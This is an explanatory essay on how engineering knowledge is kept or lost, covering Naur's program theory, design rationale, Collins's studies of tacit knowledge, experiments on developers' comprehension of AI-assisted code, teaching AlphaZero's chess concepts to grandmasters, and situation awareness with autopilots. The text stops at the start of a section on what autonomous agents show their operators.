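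Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group A supplied the annotated program text, written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, several of group B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

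Naur calls a program alive as long as a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. People notice that it is dead only when they want a change and nobody can make it intelligently. To revive the program, a new team would have to rebuild its theory, which Naur considers "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. He recommends discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

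### Can documents restore the theory?

The compiler case supports a weaker claim. Group B had good documents and still made poor proposals, so the documents were not enough for that group at that time. Naur doesn't say what group B might have understood after another year of study. He also warns that a revived theory may differ from the original, which suggests that the impossibility applies only to recovering the same theory, and a different one might still be good enough to make a change.

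Naur's argument in principle is that nobody can reduce the relevant similarities to rules, just as nobody can write down rules for recognising a face. Even if this is true, a reader might learn to recognise the similarities by studying examples, and a program is full of examples. In the blog post *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics likewise objects that the program itself transmits part of the theory. The heat pump's code contains the number five, a trace of what the compressor needs. A reader can't learn the reason from that number, but she can learn that there is something to ask about. If a new team followed Naur's advice and rewrote the controller from scratch without knowing about compressors, it would probably leave out the wait and never think to ask about it.

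Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, describe a requirements document for aircraft software that was still in use many years after the software went into service. Testers chose their tests from it, and people planning changes used it to describe what they could and could not alter. This shows that a careful document can remain useful for years. It doesn't refute Naur, though, because people who knew the software may still have been available to help. Parnas was also not a neutral judge, since he had helped write the document. A fair test would give some new teams only the documents and others both the documents and access to the people who wrote them, then compare the changes each group made.

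### What a design rationale contains

A full design rationale contains the options that the designers considered, the criteria by which they compared them, their reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and the assumptions on which the choice rests. For the five-minute wait, it might look like this:

| Part of the rationale | Entry for the wait |
|---|---|
| Options | A timer set to five minutes, a timer set to three minutes, a pressure switch, or no delay |
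| Criteria | Life of the compressor, cost, and how long a room may stay cold |
| Reasons for rejection | Three minutes leaves too little margin on a cold day; a pressure switch costs more; without a delay the compressor wears out |
| Assumptions | This compressor must not start under pressure; the pressures even out within five minutes; the controller remembers the last stop after a power cut |

The assumptions are especially useful to someone who wants to change the design, because she can check whether they still hold, for example after a change of compressor.

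A program contains only the design the programmer chose. Naur points out that calling a program simple or well structured means comparing it with other programs that would have behaved the same way, and that those other programs exist only in the programmer's understanding. Tests leave out the reasons for a design too. A test that checked that the pump stays off for five minutes would have failed when the programmer deleted the rule, and she would have known that somebody cared about the wait. But she was removing the rule on purpose, so she might have deleted the test as well.

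Documentation often leaves out the most important reasons for a design. Parnas and Clements explain that people who write it near the end of a project know the system so well that the main decisions seem obvious. They record small details instead, because they expect to forget those. An engineer who has worked with compressors for 20 years, for example, may not think the pressures worth mentioning.

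Real design is untidy, so recording everything as it happened wouldn't help much. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover facts halfway through and have to backtrack, and some designers reuse old software to save money or want to try out a favourite idea. Parnas and Clements therefore recommend "faking" a rational process. Designers should write the documents they would have written if they had worked in an ideal order, and after each change revise them as if the change had always been part of the plan. Mathematicians similarly publish a polished proof instead of their first attempt. But Parnas and Clements also record every alternative they rejected and why.

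For a maintainer, whether a reason is valid now usually matters more than whether it was the original one. Suppose someone copied the controller's five-minute wait from an older product's code. "We added it to protect the compressor" would be false, but protecting the compressor would still be a good reason to keep the wait. However, a reconstructed rationale can make an arbitrary choice look like a requirement. If five minutes was just the older product's setting, a maintainer who reads that the compressor needs exactly five minutes would have no reason to try four. The rationale should therefore also state which choices were arbitrary.

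### A change, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer wants to shorten the wait to three minutes because customers have complained about cold rooms. A careful engineer could proceed as follows:

1. **State the intended effect.** After a stop, a cold room should wait at most three minutes for heat. To judge whether this is worth doing, she needs to know what the system does. Rooms usually take much longer than five minutes to cool, so only customers who open a window soon after a stop would benefit.
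2. **Trace what depends on the wait.** For this she needs to know how the system works. Parnas and Clements recommend a table that marks, for every two programs A and B, whether A can be correct only if B is. The table would lead her to all the code that relies on the timer. The compressor is not a program, so she would have to trace that connection herself, through the relay.
3. **Recover the assumptions.** She needs to know why the designers chose five minutes. If nobody wrote it down, she can ask the compressor's manufacturer or measure how long the pressures take to even out.
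4. **Predict the side effects.** This takes knowledge of both the mechanism and the reasons. With a very narrow switching band, for instance, the pump would start more often, and the pressures would have less time to even out before each start.
5. **Test the predictions.** She checks what the changed system does, including under conditions in which the wait takes effect. In ordinary use it hardly ever does, so she might put the sensor next to the warm-air outlet.
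6. **Keep a way back.** She saves the old program, tries the new one in a few homes, and decides beforehand what would make her restore the old one. She needs to know enough about how the system fails to choose a warning sign that appears before the damage is done.

The third step can succeed even if no one ever finds out why five minutes was originally chosen, because the engineer would learn what the compressor needs now by measuring the pressures.

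### When tests can replace knowledge

Someone who changes the colour of the controller's display can skip most of these steps. If the new colour is hard to read, she will notice at once and can change it back. Trial and error is a reasonable substitute for knowledge if any fault shows up quickly and under test conditions, and if undoing the change also undoes the harm. Deleting the five-minute rule met none of these requirements. Nothing went wrong for weeks, the trouble began only when a householder moved the sensor, and restoring the rule would not have repaired the compressor.

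Thompson's program evolved a working circuit by testing roughly 200,000 candidates (50 in each of about 4,100 generations), without any information about how they worked. This was possible because each test took only seconds and a bad circuit did no damage. But the tests covered a limited range of temperatures, and the finished circuit became unreliable above that range.

Whether a change is reversible sometimes depends on another part of the system. If a thermal cut-out stopped the compressor before it suffered lasting damage, deleting the rule would lead to a service call instead of a ruined compressor. The programmer would still not know why the wait was there, but she would have a chance to find out.

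### When an AI writes the code

Someone who writes a program has at least had the chance to form a theory of it. A program written by an AI tool can work even if no one has ever had a theory of it, and in Naur's terms such a program would be dead from the start.

Storey says her student team had lost the "theory of the system", using "theory" in Naur's sense. In her account of cognitive debt, which Willison quotes, the debt is in the developers' brains, and they can lose track of a program even if the AI-written code is easy to understand. Researchers therefore have to test the people as well as the code.

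Shen and Tamkin did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers who had to learn Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, everyone completed two coding tasks, the first of which was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. They then took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and Trio's concepts. The developers with an AI assistant scored about 50 per cent, and those without one about 67 per cent. Those who had the assistant write their code scored especially low, but they chose to do this, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library rather than the reasons for the developers' own designs.

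In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues asked 69 people (47 students, 14 professional developers and 8 researchers) about code they had just written. Each participant had two tasks, such as adding features to a simple Snake game, with up to 75 minutes per task, and could use AI tools for only one of them. After each task, an AI model generated questions about the participant's code, and the study team removed any that were trivial or meaningless. Some questions were about where the code did a certain thing, and others were about why the participant had chosen a certain approach. Participants could look at their code while answering, but could not use AI.

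The median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without. After allowing for differences such as the task and the person's experience, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that using AI made a correct answer about six percentage points less likely. The drop was much larger when master's students wrote a set of tests, a task in which AI was particularly helpful. They averaged 55 per cent correct answers with AI and 93 per cent without, though only a dozen people did this task.

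The effect was about as large among the professionals and researchers alone as in the whole sample, but it was not statistically significant in this smaller group, perhaps because there were too few of them. The drop was significant for open questions, which included those about reasons, but not for questions that people could answer with a line number. The two estimates were too similar, though, to show that AI harms one kind of knowledge more than the other. The answers about reasons are also hard to interpret, because a participant could look at her code and think up a plausible reason that had played no part in her choice.

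*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment with 35 participants. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java alone, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third piece. The experimenter then planted four or five faults in each piece, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants, who had not been told to expect this, to find them.

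| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People therefore knew code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but much better than unfamiliar code. Working with AI also cut their average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15. Part of the difference in how well they knew the code came from remembering its text. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the faults they found in code written alone, and for 34 per cent of those they found in code written with AI. Someone who remembers the text can notice that a plus has become a minus without knowing why the program adds two numbers.

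Both experiments used new, small codebases. Participants in the second used a chatbot, whereas many developers now use agents that write whole features. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse than those who used a chatbot on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

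AI also affects whether people regard the code as theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 45 per cent of their submitted code their own, compared with 81 per cent for students without AI. These figures measure a feeling of ownership rather than understanding, but people who don't regard code as their own may be less inclined to learn the reasons behind it.

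### Changing the code later

Cognitive debt matters most when someone has to change the code. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analyses 621 diary entries by 207 students who built apps in teams over eight weeks. Some had accepted AI-written code that worked well, then struggled to understand it when they had to modify it weeks later. Such diaries show how the problem arises, but not how often, or whether the students would have coped better with code they had written themselves.

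Martin-Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment with 151 participants that found no consistent signs that code written with AI was harder for other developers to change. This is good evidence against the worry that AI tools produce unmaintainable code. But in both conditions, the developers who changed the code had not written it, so the experiment could not show what the original authors had failed to learn.

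AI can also help people change code they don't know. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that developers working on an existing program finished one task in about 11 minutes with the assistant GitHub Copilot and 21 without it. Their comprehension scores did not differ significantly. This could mean that they learned as much in half the time, though the title makes the result sound disappointing. One participant passed all 13 tests of the modified program but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

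In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), three of five people with AI completed a change, compared with one of five without. Everyone who understood the code well succeeded, and everyone who understood it poorly failed, with or without AI. Among people with a medium understanding, two succeeded with AI, while all three without it failed. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that AI can make up for some missing knowledge when a person already understands part of the program. The study counted whether people finished the change, so a finished change could still have caused damage like that in the heat pump, which took weeks to appear.

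How people use the tools seems to matter. One of Ahmad's students rewrote AI-generated code and made sure to understand it before using it. In the Java experiment, people who copied less of the task description into their prompts and kept less of the chatbot's code found faults faster. But the researchers didn't tell people how to use AI in either study, so careful programmers may simply rely less on the tool and also understand more.

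## What engineers know but cannot write down

An engineer may leave knowledge out of the documentation because it seems too obvious to record, or because she has no words for it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and claimed that we can know more than we can tell. This could mean only that people know many things nobody has written down yet, such as the reason for the heat pump's five-minute wait. The stronger reading is that some of what they know cannot be written down at all.

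If the weaker reading is right, the engineer can tell her successor what she knows by writing for a few afternoons, but under the stronger one some of that time would be wasted, and the successor would do better to work alongside her.

### Three obstacles to telling

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied physicists at work since the 1970s, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what stops people from telling it (*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, 2010). The examples in this table are from heating engineering.

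| Kind | What it is | Example | Obstacle to making it explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Something people could describe, but have not described to the person who needs it | The compressor must not restart until the pressures are equal | Secrecy, lack of time or space, or not realising what the other person needs to hear |
| Somatic | Something people's bodies can do, though they can't describe how | A fitter feels when a pipe joint is tight enough | The skill depends on nerves and muscles, which a description doesn't train |
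| Collective | Something that belongs to a society, like the rules of its language | A service engineer can tell whether "it's a bit chilly in here" reports a fault or makes conversation | The right answer depends on the situation, and no list of rules covers the next one |

One skill can involve several kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins's standard example of somatic knowledge is balancing on a bicycle, but he says that riding one also takes collective knowledge. A cyclist in traffic, for instance, has to know how drivers expect her to behave.

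The obstacle to putting collective knowledge into words is the hardest to see. Collins's early paper *The TEA Set* (1974) illustrates it with the letter *x* in algebra. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same whether it is written in chalk or ink, on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, but that it may stand for a different quantity in the next equation. Anyone who tries to write out all such rules ends up listing every past use of *x*, and the pupil still can't learn from the list how to handle a new use.

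### What counts as explicit

There is in fact a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist who rides at speed v and leans at an angle θ has to follow a curve of radius r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

r = v² / (g tan θ)

A bicycle moving at 5 metres per second and leaning 10 degrees stays balanced if it turns with a radius of about 14 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is about 58 metres. An engineer could use the rule that gives these figures to build a self-balancing bicycle, but a child who memorised it would still fall off. Whether this knowledge is explicit or tacit depends on whether explicit knowledge only has to be something that someone can write down, or has to be something a reader can act on.

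This ambiguity blurs Collins's categories. If a manufacturer measures how tight a good pipe joint is and prints the figure in the manual, a fitter with a torque wrench no longer needs a feel for it. The somatic knowledge has become something people can tell each other. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, a 2013 critique of Collins, disputes the third kind, arguing that his evidence concerns only interactions between people and so can't establish that a society as a whole knows anything.

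Collins does not claim much philosophical depth for his categories. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (Kiesling, 2010) quotes him as saying that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), replies to reductionists, who expect physics and chemistry to explain every human ability one day. Even if they are right, he argues, people for now have to rely on abilities that nobody can explain, and every new experiment goes through a stage in which nobody fully understands it. In the published version (Collins, 2001), he adds that he wants his classification to be useful for scientific practice rather than for philosophy.

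This is a good answer for an engineer, but accepting it means giving up most of the stronger reading. Collins describes obstacles that exist at a particular time, and some disappear when someone invents a measuring instrument.

### Building a laser from paper

His best-known evidence comes from the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, which emits pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure. It is hard to pass a current evenly through the gas at this pressure because electricity tends to jump across in an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending very short pulses of current across the laser's axis instead of along it. The laboratory had a laser running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970.

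In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. A laser suits this kind of study because it either works or doesn't, so a researcher can easily tell whether a laboratory has acquired the knowledge.

Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser, and the people who helped them had all built a laser themselves. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. Personal contact did not guarantee success, and many visits led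 only to further failures, phone calls and visits.

Competition between laboratories, rather than tacit knowledge, explains some of this. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw each other as competitors, and some of their scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. Such articles and conversations would have left out necessary details even if every detail had been easy to put into words.

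One source laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly. One sentence saying that a rough shape would do might have saved about six months and £2,000, but the source laboratory couldn't have written it, however open it wanted to be, because it didn't know. One builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the lasers worked.

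The laser study is strong evidence that documents were not enough in the first years of a new technique, but it does little to show that some of the knowledge was impossible to write down. Collins accepts that someone could have reinvented the laser without reading anything. He also mentions a later article with scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. The outcome would have been a better test, but the attempt was still under way when Collins wrote.

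### Measuring sapphire

In the sapphire case, Collins could watch some of the knowledge being passed on. The quality factor of a material, Q, measures how slowly a vibration dies away in it. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, its vibration shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size in a time of

t = Q / (πf)

The crystals in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. With a Q of 100 million, that takes about 13 minutes, and with a Q of 20 million, less than three.

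Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. Yet it is much easier to get a reading that is too low than one that is too high, because whatever holds the crystal also drains energy from it:

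1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(losses)

Suppose the crystal has a Q of 400 million, but losses in the thread and clamp alone would limit it to 50 million. The experimenter then measures about 44 million and may well attribute the low value to the sapphire.

In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they didn't obtain a high Q on either visit. The Moscow physicist left a piece of sapphire behind. After three weeks and 20 different suspensions, the highest Q the Glasgow group had reached was about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week's work they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

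Collins describes what the Glasgow group had picked up by then:

- They hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate along with it.
- They used fine silk instead of piano wire.
- They stopped pumping out nearly all the air before trial runs, which halved the preparation time.
- They greased the thread with lard, or by running it behind an ear. This only worked for people with the right kind of skin.
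- They kept making tiny adjustments for days before they believed a reading.

Most of these can be written down, as Collins's article shows. An earlier book by the Moscow group had mentioned pork fat and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for just a diagram. The right amount of grease is more likely to resist description. One experimenter judged from the band of grease on the crystal that there wasn't quite enough, and said "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much". Collins assigns the greasing to three of the five categories he was using at the time, which shows how much they overlap.

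An American-grown sample also gave a high Q, so special Russian crystals can't explain the success. Persistence is a likelier rival explanation. The Glasgow physicists had come home from Moscow convinced that the result was real, and they kept trying through months of failure. As Collins stresses, the visits may have helped as much by giving them a reason to continue as by teaching them a skill. Personal contact was apparently not essential, since an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999.

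He recommends that experimenters publish how difficult a measurement was, for instance how many runs it took at first and how many it takes now. A reader who knows that success took 165 attempts will not give up after 20.

Both groups of physicists could visit someone who had already succeeded. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) consider what happens when no such person is left. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections, they argue that documents were not enough, because the work also depended on judgement that designers learned from one another. If design stopped and the last designers died without successors, anyone who started again would have to partly reinvent the weapons rather than copy them.

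### Too tacit or too much?

Documentation can also fail when everything is written down, because there can be too much for any one person to know. Suppose a manufacturer documents a large system completely, in ten million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 28,000 hours to read them, or some 17 years of full-time work. Reading every line would still not be enough to understand the system, because the parts affect each other, and the number of pairs grows from 45 for ten parts to about 50 million for 10,000.

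When a system has more code and documentation than one person can read, engineers can divide it among several people, index the documents, have software check the connections, or build something simpler. None of this helps with tacit knowledge, because nobody has written it down. To deal with tacit knowledge, a company has to let newcomers work alongside experienced staff, or develop equipment that makes the skill unnecessary. Working alongside experienced staff does little about volume, because they haven't read everything either. Confusing the two problems can make things worse. If a company asks each retiring engineer for a thousand pages of reminiscences, it may preserve a few useful facts, but it also gives the successors more to search.

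One way to tell whether the documents lack something or are just too long to absorb quickly is to give a capable newcomer all of them and plenty of time. If she eventually succeeds, the problem was volume. If she fails, but an hour with the right colleague then shows her how to proceed, something was probably missing from the documents. Naur's compiler case is hard to classify because the documents contained the necessary sentences, but the second group did not recognise their importance.

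A large volume of detail can create tacit knowledge. A difficult experiment has too many potentially important details for an expert to mention them all, and a beginner doesn't know which to ask about. The same is true of a large system. Someone who knows which three of the 10,000 pages of documentation to read before working on the pump has relational knowledge that no single page contains.

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter worries that AI systems doing science might express their findings in concepts unlike ours, and that they might produce more findings than any institution could read. He treats these as one problem but proposes separate tools for it. One is a place to store AI-generated findings so that people can query them, and the other is a system built to explain findings rather than make them. Storage would help with the volume of findings, but it would not help people understand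 them.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

Chess programs already pose this second difficulty. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and soon played better than any person. Its knowledge is in one sense completely explicit, because anyone with the file of its weights can copy all of it to another computer. But people can't learn chess by reading the weights, just as a child can't learn to ride a bicycle from a formula.

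In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many close correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts that people don't have, and tried to teach those concepts to some of the world's best players.

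AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a second list that gives each of those numbers a weight. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find a vector, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero rates best with lines it rates worse, and look for weights that score positions in the best line higher. Suppose three numbers describe a position, and they are (2, 5, 1) in the best line and (2, 1, 4) in a worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 1, so it separates the two positions using only the middle number. The real lists are far longer, and the method favours vectors that use few of the numbers.

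This produces many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filter in two ways. A concept has to be teachable, which they test by checking whether another AI system can learn it from examples. It also has to be new, meaning that it contains information absent from human games. For each remaining concept, they pick positions where it is especially prominent and use AlphaZero's continuation as the solution.

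Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve such puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. They learned from an expert's examples, without being given definitions of the concepts, much as the Glasgow physicists had learned about grease.

The later version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), rightly calls the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, easier puzzles in the final round, or getting used to AlphaZero's style. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, so a player could score well without being able to explain why the move was good. A concept's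 absence from recorded games also doesn't prove that it was new to the players, who may know ideas they seldom get to use.

Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that another machine failed to learn, so their result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many. The discarded concepts may have been meaningless, or they may have been the ones furthest beyond human chess.

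Other researchers have since extended the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports further strategic concepts found there. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to put a chess network's concepts into words, but only concepts that already had names. It finds vectors in Leela for concepts that an older program, Stockfish 8, can already score, and passes the most relevant ones to a language model that writes a commentary.

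One possible objection is that an apparent concept may be a memory of familiar patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. The paper examines a different network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in shuffled order. Unlike AlphaZero, this network doesn't search ahead when choosing moves, so its failure doesn't show that AlphaZero's concepts are equally brittle, but it suggests testing them in Chess960 too.

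In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) make such a test part of their definition of a good explanation. They judge an explanation of a move by whether the idea it describes carries over to new positions. By this standard, leading language models explained chess moves poorly and often just described what was on the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appear after one move but not after an alternative, which nearly tripled the average score. But the scoring is automatic, so a high score does not show that a human player would learn anything from the explanation.

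## Knowing what an automated system is doing and will do next

A pilot has to understand an autopilot while the aircraft is moving, whereas a grandmaster can study AlphaZero's moves without a time limit. Human factors researchers call this moment-to-moment understanding situation awareness. According to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, research on it grew mainly out of investigations of aviation accidents. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) sets out a widely used theory with three levels: perception of the relevant facts, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of what will happen next.

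### A number with two meanings

Suppose an autopilot can descend in two modes. In angle mode, "33" on the display means a slope of 3.3 degrees, and in speed mode it means 3,300 feet per minute. A separate button selects whether the aircraft follows its track over the ground or a compass heading. Pressing that button also changes the descent mode from angle to speed, but the display still shows "33".

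A pilot has set a descent slope of 3.3 degrees. Air traffic control asks her to fly a certain heading, so she presses the button that selects heading mode. The display now reads "HDG" and "33", and she reads both correctly. But she has forgotten that the button also switches the descent setting from an angle to a vertical speed, so she takes 33 to mean 3.3 degrees when it means 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a slope of 3.3 degrees means losing about 880 feet a minute. From 3,000 feet above the ground, she expects almost three and a half minutes before the aircraft is down, but she has 55 seconds.

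Her perception was right but her comprehension was wrong, which made her projection wrong too. This is mode confusion, in which an operator misjudges which mode the automation is in. The pilot beside her may comprehend that they are in speed mode and descending steeply, but be too busy with the radio to project how soon they will reach the ground.

The heat pump's display could cause a similar confusion if it only read "off", because a householder who saw that at 18 °C couldn't tell whether the controller was in its five-minute wait or had broken down.

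### Present awareness and lasting knowledge

A pilot can learn about a button's side effect from a manual and still know it next year. But she has to be in the cockpit to find out which mode is active, and her answer goes out of date as soon as someone presses the button. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. For example, an engineer at home may know everything about how the autopilot works but not what it is doing now. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) draws a related distinction between long-term and working memory, which he connects with how fast things change.

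Comprehension and projection both depend on lasting knowledge. To get from "HDG" and "33" to the right descent rate, the pilot has to know what the button does. To project, the pilot also has to know whether the autopilot will level off by itself. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's classification of errors, which lists a missing or incomplete mental model under both levels. The classification also lists relying too much on default values, which comes close to the pilot's mistake, and assuming that a current trend will continue. Errors of perception have other causes, such as a reading that is hard to see or that nobody checked.

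Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* says that people do not have to perceive, comprehend and project in the order the levels are numbered, because mental models also direct the search for data. For example, a pilot who expects the aircraft to level off at 1,000 feet starts with a projection and uses it to decide when to look at the altimeter. She may also know roughly how high she is without looking, from the last reading and the time since. So the levels are better understood as grades of awareness than as steps in a procedure, although comprehension based on no past or present observation is a guess.

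### Freezing the simulation

Researchers can test awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes as the most common objective method. They pause a simulated task without warning, black out the screens and ask questions about the situation. If they had frozen the descent at 3,000 feet, they might have asked the first pilot these:

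| Level | Question | Her answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What number does the descent display show? | 33 | 33 |
| Comprehension | How fast is the aircraft descending? | About 880 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Projection | How high will it be in 30 seconds if nobody intervenes? | About 2,560 feet | 1,350 feet |

The main alternative to SAGAT is to have people rate their own awareness after the task. The pilot would probably have given herself a good rating, since she didn't know anything was wrong. SAGAT would have exposed the error, but it interrupts the task, and people who have been asked about altitude may watch the altimeter more closely afterwards.

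*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment that tested people's awareness of the current situation and their lasting knowledge of how an AI teammate behaves. They played four rounds of a simulated reconnaissance mission with the teammate. The researchers paused each round three times to ask questions such as where both players were and how healthy they were. In a separate quiz, people predicted what the teammate would do in a given scenario. A player could do well on the quiz and still lose track of the teammate during the game.

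### Do the scores predict performance?

Endsley reviewed studies that compared awareness with performance and reported strong correlations, averaging about 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But she averaged only the correlations that were positive and at least marginally significant. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) went back to 38 of her 46 papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of which her filter would exclude. The average of all 241 was 0.29.

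Filtering by significance exaggerates the average because the studies were small, with a median of 24 people. In a study of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant, so Endsley's average excludes any weaker one.

She also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if it contained at least one significant correlation. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people comes out significant only 41 per cent of the time. But a paper with three independent tests has a good chance of at least one success:

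1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

So about four in five such papers would get full marks, even though most of the individual tests would fail.

A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash (2021), of 678 effects from 77 papers, found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Squaring this gives about 0.07, so differences in awareness account for roughly 7 per cent of the differences in performance. The plausible range for individual effects runs from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness may go with slightly worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, calls the relation moderate. The relation may also be curved, as Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) report in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*.

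Awareness can matter even when it correlates only weakly with performance. Wickens distinguishes awareness from the choice of what to do. A pilot who knows exactly what is happening can still pull the wrong lever, and one who has lost track may avoid trouble because the automation happens to do the right thing. A handful of questions is also only a rough measure of awareness. But a designer can't assume that a display that raises SAGAT scores will also improve performance, so she has to test performance as well.

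### Is "lost situation awareness" an explanation?

The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept of situation awareness could lead to circular reasoning. An investigator might say that a pilot crashed because she had lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as evidence that she had lost it. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later called situation awareness a folk model, a familiar label that sounds like an explanation but replaces one broad term with another. They argued that such labels fit any outcome, so no evidence can refute them.

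Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can distinguish awareness from attention, memory, mental workload, decisions and performance. In her reply, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley attributes the criticisms of her model to misreadings. For example, she answers the charge that the model is static by pointing out that it contains a feedback loop between gathering information and acting.

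SAGAT avoids the circularity Flach described, because researchers record the answers without reference to how well the person performs. The modest correlations between awareness and performance also support Parasuraman and his colleagues on this point, since the correlation would be close to 1 if awareness were just another name for good performance. However, keeping only the results in which awareness predicts performance makes the argument circular again, and Bakdash and colleagues say Endsley did this in her review.

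Flach's objection still applies to an accident report whose only evidence of lost awareness is the accident. "She did not realise that the heading button changes the descent mode" is a better explanation than "she lost awareness" because an investigator can check it against the pilot's training and the button's design, and because it suggests what to change.

### What an agent should show

An autonomous agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used Endsley's levels to propose what such an agent should show the person responsible for it. The autopilot could meet their proposal like this:

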